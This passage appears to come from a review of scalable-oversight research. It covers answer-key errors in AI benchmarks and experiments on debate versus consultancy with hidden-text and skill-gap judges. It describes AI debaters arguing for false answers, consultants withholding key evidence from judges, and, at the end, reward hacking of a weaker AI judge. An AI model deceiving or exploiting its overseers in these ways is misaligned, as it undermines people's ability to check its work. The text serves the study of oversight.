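Up to 26% of the questions, or 35% without the adjustment, may therefore have originally had a faulty key or no clear answer. The real share was probably lower, because experts also make mistakes on good questions without noticing. Still, specialists disagreed fairly often about questions that the writers had tried to make objective.

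The main version of GPQA has 448 questions. The GPQA Diamond subset has the 198 that most of the non-experts got wrong and for which both checking experts gave the keyed answer (or one did and the other had made an obvious mistake). The expert condition works like the ambiguity filter in QuALITY and should raise a judge's accuracy, while the non-expert condition lowers the accuracy of any judge who resembles the non-experts. The resulting gap between experts and non-experts suits a sandwiching experiment, but it is wider than the gap on science questions not selected this way.

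### Errors in the answer keys

Some errors remain after all this checking. For the collection *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues prepared a correct and a flawed solution to each question in GPQA Diamond. Their expert annotators marked the material for all but seven (3.5%) of the 198 questions as reliable, meaning the question and its options were unambiguous and ready to use.

Model scores point to a similar figure. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. A model that answered every question correctly would still lose a mark wherever the key was wrong, so this score suggests at most about 4% of the keys are wrong. But a model can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question writer or by having seen the answers in training.

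Gema and colleagues reviewed MMLU's questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% contain an error, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred language model. The report also cites an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten older test sets. Its own audit of 15 benchmark sets, most relevant to Arabic, removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a set about culture to 18.2% for a medical one. The audit could not detect faults in questions that all the models it used answered correctly.

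Automatic methods help reviewers decide where to look, but they miss many faulty questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), the automatic signals found two to four of the nine faulty MMLU questions that experts had identified in a sample of 373. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did better with a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. Some of the flagged questions had no single defensible answer, and others had inherited errors from older datasets, because developers often copy labels between benchmarks without checking them.

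Some answer keys are wrong even in school mathematics. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many keys in GSM8K, a collection of word problems, treat depreciation or percentage growth as a fixed amount per year.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, has the highest error rates. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that they banned open-ended and subjective questions and accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. They did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. They later had students from top American universities solve samples of 200 questions and, after discussion with the question writers, estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the keys. The figure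 was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, but would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported a higher rate for biology and chemistry. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

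Selecting questions that models fail is likely to raise the share with wrong keys. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 stumped the models. Suppose that only 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key. Nearly all of these would have passed the filter, because a model that gave the right answer would have been marked wrong. Wrong keys would then have made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The same can happen when test builders keep questions that non-experts get wrong, unless they also require experts or careful readers to agree with the key, as Khan and colleagues and the makers of GPQA Diamond did. Requiring this agreement makes a hard dataset's key trustworthy, but it also removes ambiguous questions.

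Repairing a key can have the same side effect. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all of Humanity's Last Exam and, as a further check, had models attempt each question eight times. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections concerned only the worked solution, so these figures do not show that most of the keys were wrong. But when they retested the models on the revised exam, accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 12 points.

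Corrections were attempted only in subjects where experts can reliably verify an answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. In physics, engineering, the humanities and a mixed category, reviewers could not decide whether the question was sound for about 67% to 77% of the questions that failed the first check. Dropping the uncertain questions to get a clean answer key also shifts the test toward subjects with checkable answers.

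One of their corrections shows how hard it can be to tell an error from an ambiguity. In the technique being tested, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who had watched such a system run might still defend the original.

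### How wrong keys change the score

On a test with two options, a judge's verdict matches the key if both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of questions with a wrong key. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the key, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge who is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 86% of the time on a test with 5% wrong keys (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86). If the estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions that are faulty all had wrong keys, the same judge would score 84.8%. With the 15.4% disagreement rate from Humanity's Last Exam as the share of wrong keys, the score would be 77.7%.

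Rearranging the formula shows what happens to comparisons between protocols:

measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e)(a − 50%)

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, every judge's margin over guessing shrinks by a tenth. Judges who were actually right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy would score 84.2% and 75.2%, so debate's lead would shrink from ten points to nine.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that had split the leading models or on which all twelve models in the study had been marked wrong. Where the auditor objected to a published key, a second AI reviewer tried to defend it. The objection stood for 125 questions. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead.

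The formula assumes that when the keyed option is wrong, the other option is right, but some questions have two equally good options or no good option. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automatic audit of a clinical calculation benchmark flagged 26.6% of the labels as likely errors, and that for some questions the right response was that no answer was available. A judge choosing between two equally good or bad options would match the key about half the time. If 5% of the questions were like this, the judge who is right on 90% of the others would score 88%.

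The more important assumption is that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. A judge may share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, and a model acting as judge may have learned the benchmark's answers in training. Suppose 5% of questions are wrongly keyed, and a judge is right on 90% of the correctly keyed questions but chooses the keyed wrong answer on 80% of the others. Its true accuracy would be 86.5%, but it would score 89.5%. Wrong keys can therefore make a judge look better than it is. They can also change rankings if some judges or protocols share more of the key's mistakes than others, which may be why Gema and colleagues found that errors could affect the ranking of models in the worst-affected MMLU subjects.

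### What a correct verdict measures

A test with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the ability that people use them to measure. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, states that the exam tests structured academic problems "rather than open-ended research" and that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

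The longer, earlier version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, similarly criticizes much of the field of oversight experiments for relying on school mathematics, summaries of long texts and artificially generated problems. It calls these tasks "arguably unrepresentative" of the difficult problems on which AI systems will need oversight, and adds that success may not carry over from tasks that are difficult only because the experimenters restrict what the judge can read or search for.

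They also object to scoring only the verdict, because a judge may reject a flawed solution for a bad reason and still match the key. Their datasets contain long solutions to questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed solutions, so researchers can test whether a judge finds the actual error as well as whether its verdict is right.

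The 2026 version reports both results. It scores verdicts with F1, a measure that falls when a judge rejects correct solutions or accepts flawed ones.

| Percentages | Verdict (F1) | Flawed cases in which the judge found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, best model result | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| Medical questions, one clinician | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, best model result | 79.9 | 69.1 |
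| Arguments about computer code, best model result | 97.0 | 76.8 |
| Arguments about computer code, human experts | 89.0 | 59.6 |

The two columns use different measures, so the exact gaps mean little. A harder test by Recchia and colleagues shows the problem more directly. They selected arguments with the right verdict on whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. An experiment that scores only verdicts would mark a judge correct for accepting such an argument. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' low score may partly reflect the difficulty of agreeing on what the fault was.

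*FindTheFlaws* makes oversight tests harder, but not more ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues evaluated models only on material their annotators had marked as reliable. In the datasets with a label for every sentence, they also kept only sentences that a majority of experts had classed as either correct or flawed. The datasets can therefore show how judges handle specialist work, but not work on which specialists disagree.

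The same difficulty affects tests that look more like office work. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits benchmarks in which a model must apply a written policy to a particular case. In some, the procedures for generating and checking the answer key shared an error, so the check confirmed the mistake. The paper also notes that earlier researchers had to clarify an ambiguity in one benchmark's airline rules. This gave each case a single correct answer, but real airline staff would have to decide how to read an unclear rule as part of their job.

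## Experiments that hide a text from the judge

Besides an answer key, an oversight experiment needs a judge who is at a disadvantage to the AI. A simple way to create this disadvantage is to let the AI read a text that the judge cannot see. This creates an information gap, in which the judge may be as capable as the AI but lacks the evidence. Most of the best-known results in favour of debate come from experiments of this kind.

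Khan and colleagues use a typical set-up. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story from QuALITY. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The two copies then debate a question about the story for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The judge sees only the question, the two possible answers and the debate.

A judge who cannot read the story needs some protection against invented evidence. Debaters therefore mark their quotations, and a program compares each one with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program labels exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified, and the judge is instructed not to trust unverified ones. Consultants have the same tool and twice as many words per argument, so the total length limit is the same under both protocols.

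### One debate from start to finish

One of Khan and colleagues' questions was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers described her as the friend and neighbour of a character called Eddie. In the correct one, the two also go on a prospecting hike, find no radioactivity and have lunch. In the wrong one, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on a hike through the hills behind the college.

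The debater with the correct answer quoted Eddie insisting that there must be uranium around and later suggesting that they eat their sandwiches and go home. The other debater quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive in a reactor. Eddie does say this in the story, but not on the hike, and the quotation tool checks only the words.

In the second round, the debater with the correct answer objected that this conversation took place over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The opponent replied that the timing didn't matter because Teena was learning from Eddie throughout the story. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. Khan and colleagues comment that a single consultant could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

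### From no effect to a clear gain

The first experiments with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three short extracts from the story. 194 online workers judged which answer was right. The story was only partly hidden from these workers, who had 90 seconds to look through it.

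The workers saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had called the most tempting. On these questions, the extracts raised the workers' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so perhaps the judges were missing the back-and-forth of a real debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges were chosen because they had done well in a pilot, and they had five minutes for each judgement. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments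 as well. The drop was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear gain from debate, in an experiment that hid the story from the judge entirely. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could question them and decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04).

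When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text as people did and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it also rarely convinced judges of a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one.

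Khan and colleagues then found a gain with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive.

| Accuracy (%) | Model as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Full story | 92.5 | not measured |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 47 questions, and the 60% comes from a separate batch of 24. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive AI debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive AI consultants made it less accurate. If that pattern holds for stronger models, debate will become more useful as models improve.

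Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with the model judge but only ten with human judges. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explains that the model judge was too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer, so even if such a judge believed every consultant who was right, it would also believe 80% of those who were wrong, and it could not score above 60%. The ten-point lead with human judges, which matches the lead in the experiment with human debaters, is therefore a better guide to debate's advantage.

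The theory behind debate requires debaters to be trained to win, but none of the experiments above trained them this way. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to write arguments that would convince a judge, while also training the judge on the correct answers. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. However, a judge who saw only the questions and answers scored about 67%, and there was no strong sign that better debaters made the judge more accurate.

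According to Michael, Samuel Arnesen led a 2024 follow-up that fine-tuned a Llama model to debate and dealt with the problem of the gullible judge by using one trained to have well-calibrated confidence. Debate was the only protocol tested under which judge accuracy rose significantly as the AI became more persuasive.

### Why the early and later results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a gain and Parrish and colleagues did not. The debates Michael's group ran had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another reply. Their judges could ask questions and had to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn more from that than from the arguments.

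In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did not improve after the first two rounds. This casts doubt on the importance of questions and extra rounds and makes the hidden story the most likely explanation.

The experiments also differed in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the extracts chosen by both sides. In the later experiments, the quotations were part of the debate, and the comparison judges had either no access to the story or only the quotations that one consultant had picked.

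The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Khan and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, with a model as judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because those with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When debaters could quote but not argue, accuracy was much higher than in ordinary debates. As in the 2022 experiments, the judge benefited from the quotations but not from the surrounding prose. Exchanging only quotations is still a kind of debate, though, because each side chooses which passages to quote.

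### Whether a hidden text flatters debate

Sixteen of Khan and colleagues' human judges answered a survey, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotations. If so, their accuracy depends on the debaters having something to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another version of the story. They add that stronger models may know things that they cannot easily cite. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, which may come from many cases and have no short justification.

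A complete text also lets the judge draw conclusions from what is missing. In one of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the AI consultant had to argue that a character called Conners was upset because of a dressing-down from a senator. When the judge asked for the passage in which this happened, the consultant had none, admitted that it was relying on inference, and lost. The judge's reasoning was sound because the consultant had the whole story and good reason to quote such a passage. In an office, by contrast, a complaint may be missing from the records only because nobody wrote it down.

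Some evidence points the other way. Both teams dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, so judges rarely had a single decisive line to go on. Judges also didn't succeed just by seeing more of the text, since they did better in Michael and colleagues' debates, which revealed 3.5% of the story on average, than in their consultancies, which revealed 5.8%. In 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it, and an opposing debater would have had good reason to quote that evidence.

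Even so, some questions that passed the filters were hard to settle with quotations. Khan and colleagues found this difficulty in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. This figure, like the one for answers that required guesses beyond the text, covers only the failures, so it is at most weak evidence that such questions lower accuracy.

Some of the questions were also still ambiguous. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the keyed answer was correct. The debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. The judges were told to choose the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so on an arguable question they could guess what the writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, the right reading of an unclear question depends on who is asking and why. The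 debaters would have to find that out, and might manipulate the person into accepting a reading that suited them.

The comparison with an unaided judge is misleading for a different reason. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both the model and the human judges, but the unaided judges had seen none of the story. Reading some of a story should help people answer questions about it, so the 28 points combine the value of the debate with the value of any access to the text.

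Khan and colleagues turned to hidden texts after debate had failed on other tasks. They first tried debate on ten benchmarks, with nothing hidden and the same model as debater and judge. Debate beat the model's usual ways of answering on only one. It also did not help a weaker judge assess stronger debaters. Michael reports that Kenton and colleagues had no positive results on exam questions without a source text either. Changing the task was sensible, because a judge who can answer a question from its own knowledge may ignore the debate. But it means that the large gains come from a type of task they chose partly because debate worked on it.

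### Hidden evidence as a form of expertise

Michael and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that it resembles judging a system that knows far more than the judge. This is fair for some kinds of work. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI to search ten years of a company's emails will never read them, but can check a quotation in seconds. The hidden story is a worse model of oversight where the AI has a better sense than the judge of which evidence matters, or can follow an argument that the judge cannot.

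A defender can add that the missing text does not matter when comparing debate only with consultancy, because debaters and consultants have the same story and quotation tool, and the judge sees the story in neither case. This answers the complaint about the unaided judge and supports the claim that debate beats consultancy on questions about a text. However, 88% is still not a reasonable estimate of a judge's accuracy on decisions with no complete record to quote from. Debate's ten-point lead may also shrink on such decisions, because an opponent is most useful when it can produce the evidence that a consultant would have left out.

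Consultancy is also probably easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) remarks that when debate beats consultancy, this shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, which is how much better an AI does under a protocol by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. An experimenter has the AI argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. Then

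agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₂

If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that an AI does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

In open consultancy, a judge who believes everything can score well without providing real oversight. The agent score difference for such a judge is zero, because p₁ and p₂ are both 1. The measure also doesn't require an assumption about how often a consultant is wrong. In a debate between identical models that write at the same time, both runs give the judge the same transcript, so p₂ equals 1 − p₁ and the measure increases with the judge's confidence in the true answer.

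Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using a version that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, consultancy about 0.3, and a judge with no help 1.24. An experiment that compared debate only with consultancy would have made debate look much more valuable than it was, because debate was only a little better than no help.

The unaided judge did well here because it could work out the problems itself. When the story is hidden, a judge who can only guess would score about zero, and almost any protocol that supplied a few relevant quotations would do better. The new measure makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, but it cannot show how debate would do without a text to quote. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that protocols may do well in such experiments only because the questions have known answers.

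### When the judge can check a few claims

The quotation tool checks every quotation and is always right about whether the words are in the story. A small experiment in 2026 tested an arrangement that gave the judge less help. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to its rival's. The questions required several facts and were meant to leave some uncertainty, though each still had an answer marked as correct.

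Two copies of an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, could see the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not see the description or any verified quotations, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a claim and receive the reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Judge accuracy (%) | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
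|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 | not tested |

A few checks made both judges less accurate. The larger judge recovered fully with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates, while each of the others comes from 318. The smaller judge's drop in accuracy after one check could easily be due to chance.

The larger judge mostly went wrong when it checked a claim by the honest debater and got a misleading "no". In one case it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but did not say whether anyone had disputed it, so the reply should have been "not addressed". Instead it was "no", which made a true claim look false. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded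 that this debater must be right.

The 98.1% without any checks is surprising, because Khan and colleagues expected debaters to be able to lie freely if the judge had no verified evidence. Llama may be bad at lying, as GPT-4 was in 2023. The correct answers may also have been recognisable from their wording, and the experiment did not test this with a judge who saw only the question and the two answers. The high figure is therefore weak evidence that debate can work without quotations.

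The fall in accuracy is more informative, because the same judges did worse on the same debates once they could do a little checking. Many overseers in practice are in a similar position. They have time to check two or three claims, and their sources are sometimes wrong or don't cover the point. Judges in the QuALITY experiments had every quotation checked for them without error, so their accuracy probably overestimates how accurate such overseers would be.

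## Experiments in which the judge lacks skill

A judge can have all the relevant material and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. For example, someone who cannot program may have a program's full code and not know what it does. This is a skill gap, a disadvantage caused by lesser ability rather than missing text. People who oversee very capable AI systems will often face one, and a tool that verifies quotations will not help them.

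Several teams have tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. They still used questions with an answer key, so their results show whether debate works when debaters have no text to quote, but not whether it works on ambiguous decisions.

### Debate with and without a hidden text

The broadest comparison is by Kenton and colleagues (2024). Their debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Five tasks had no such text: MMLU, science questions from GPQA, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods. The last task used questions about images, which the judge could also see.

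| Task type | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B as judge |
| No hidden text | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B |
| Images | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but probably not too weak to follow them. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate helped these two judges only slightly, if at all. Even on tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it was given the text to read.

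Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on the consultant being told which side to argue. When the AI could choose its own side, judges were better at noticing its mistakes with debate than with open consultancy, but worse at recognising its correct answers, and they were no more accurate overall.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate on tasks with a hidden text, but the choice of debater mattered less on other tasks. A likely reason is that judges who can see everything depend less on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate was unfamiliar to the judge models because developers had trained them mainly to answer questions, and that some training in judging might help.

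They then examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. The other 12 were about questions from TruthfulQA. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that supported it.

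Those six debates are some of the most direct evidence that ambiguity makes judges less accurate. But the evidence is weak because, like Khan and colleagues' analysis of mistakes, it covers only failures. The same team left out MMLU's business ethics questions, as Khan and colleagues had done, because those questions lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University tried to create a much wider skill gap by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. As *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes, each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. AI models argued for the outputs, and the judge could use a search engine.

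Five judges took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions, and the judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder functions, and the judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

These numbers are far too small to show which protocol is better. The high accuracy in consultancy was also a problem, because the group wanted to test debate in a setting where a dishonest AI could fool the judge. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world", which has none. A consultant who had to argue that the answer was one could only appeal to an "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of the code. One judge also reported working out an answer step by step without help, so the skill gap was smaller than the researchers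 had intended.

Harder questions caused other problems. Claude refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, and debaters with the right answer made more mistakes. The group dropped the project in this form. The postmortem's author does not count the results against debate, because the models argued so poorly for wrong answers that the test was not valid.

The pilots do show how a clear-cut answer can protect a judge from being misled. If a short calculation settles a question, anyone defending the wrong answer will eventually have to contradict the code or themselves, and a judge with little skill can notice this. But a debater who wrongly recommends rewriting an old program instead of repairing it doesn't have to contradict anything. Judges' accuracy on questions about a function's output therefore probably overestimates their accuracy on such decisions.

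### Debate about a solution that the judge can see

Two years later, newer models produced larger gains. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. Another copy, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why. Both then made further speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic.

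One set of tasks was 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection. A solution was correct if it passed hidden tests. The other set was 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. An answer was correct only if every cell matched.

Because the proposers were right more often than not, a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

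F1 for correct solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, with correct and wrong swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 75.6% for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.8%.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) |
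|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the larger Qwen pairing, the share of all cases in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In 94% to 99% of cases on these three pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate.

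A commenter on the online write-up of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges accept more solutions in consultancy and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even if they are no less informative. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 50%, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 40%. The concern is reasonable, but according to the updated write-up, this effect explained only about one point of debate's 14-point advantage in the larger Qwen pairing. Debate also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 points in that pairing, 10.8 with Gemini and 10.9 with Claude.

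The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical and construct its own checks. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pairing simpler instructions, consultancy improved a lot and debate hardly changed, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains measured there may also be too large.

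### Why criticism helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic can tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can when it sees only the solution, and if the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that cannot explain why only three judges benefited. The difference between the pairings was whether the critic was better than the judge. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, this judge did much better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

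To find out whether judges checked the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning in cases where their verdicts were right. The three judges that benefited from debate did some checking of their own in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No human checked Claude's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by labelling errors alone.

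A programming problem about building a tree illustrates how criticism can help. A rooted tree is a set of points, or nodes, that branch out from a single node, the root. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes at or below it. Given two numbers, n and s, a program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

The smallest possible total comes from a star, where every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size one:

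smallest possible s = n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program ruled out only values of s below n. For three nodes, it would try to build a tree with a total of three, although the smallest possible total is five.

Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the problem's examples and one trivial case, produced a table of ticks, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the limit should be 2n − 1, the judge worked out the limit itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The rejection was correct, since the program passed only four of ten hidden tests.

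A correct objection doesn't help if the judge ignores it. In another debate, a critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

It is less clear how much the successful judges relied on their own checks. Elasky and colleagues suspect in their later write-up that the judges were mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which judges also find hard. But if judges mainly copy the critic, their accuracy on new kinds of decision will depend mostly on the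 critic's accuracy on them.

Curated tasks make checking unusually easy. The judge could settle the question about the tree by adding three small numbers. If a critic objects that a business plan underestimates how competitors will respond, the objection may be just as important, but the judge has no small case to test and may have to decide on the critic's word alone.

### Training a model against a weaker judge

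The models in these experiments were instructed to debate but not trained to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts determine the rewards. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

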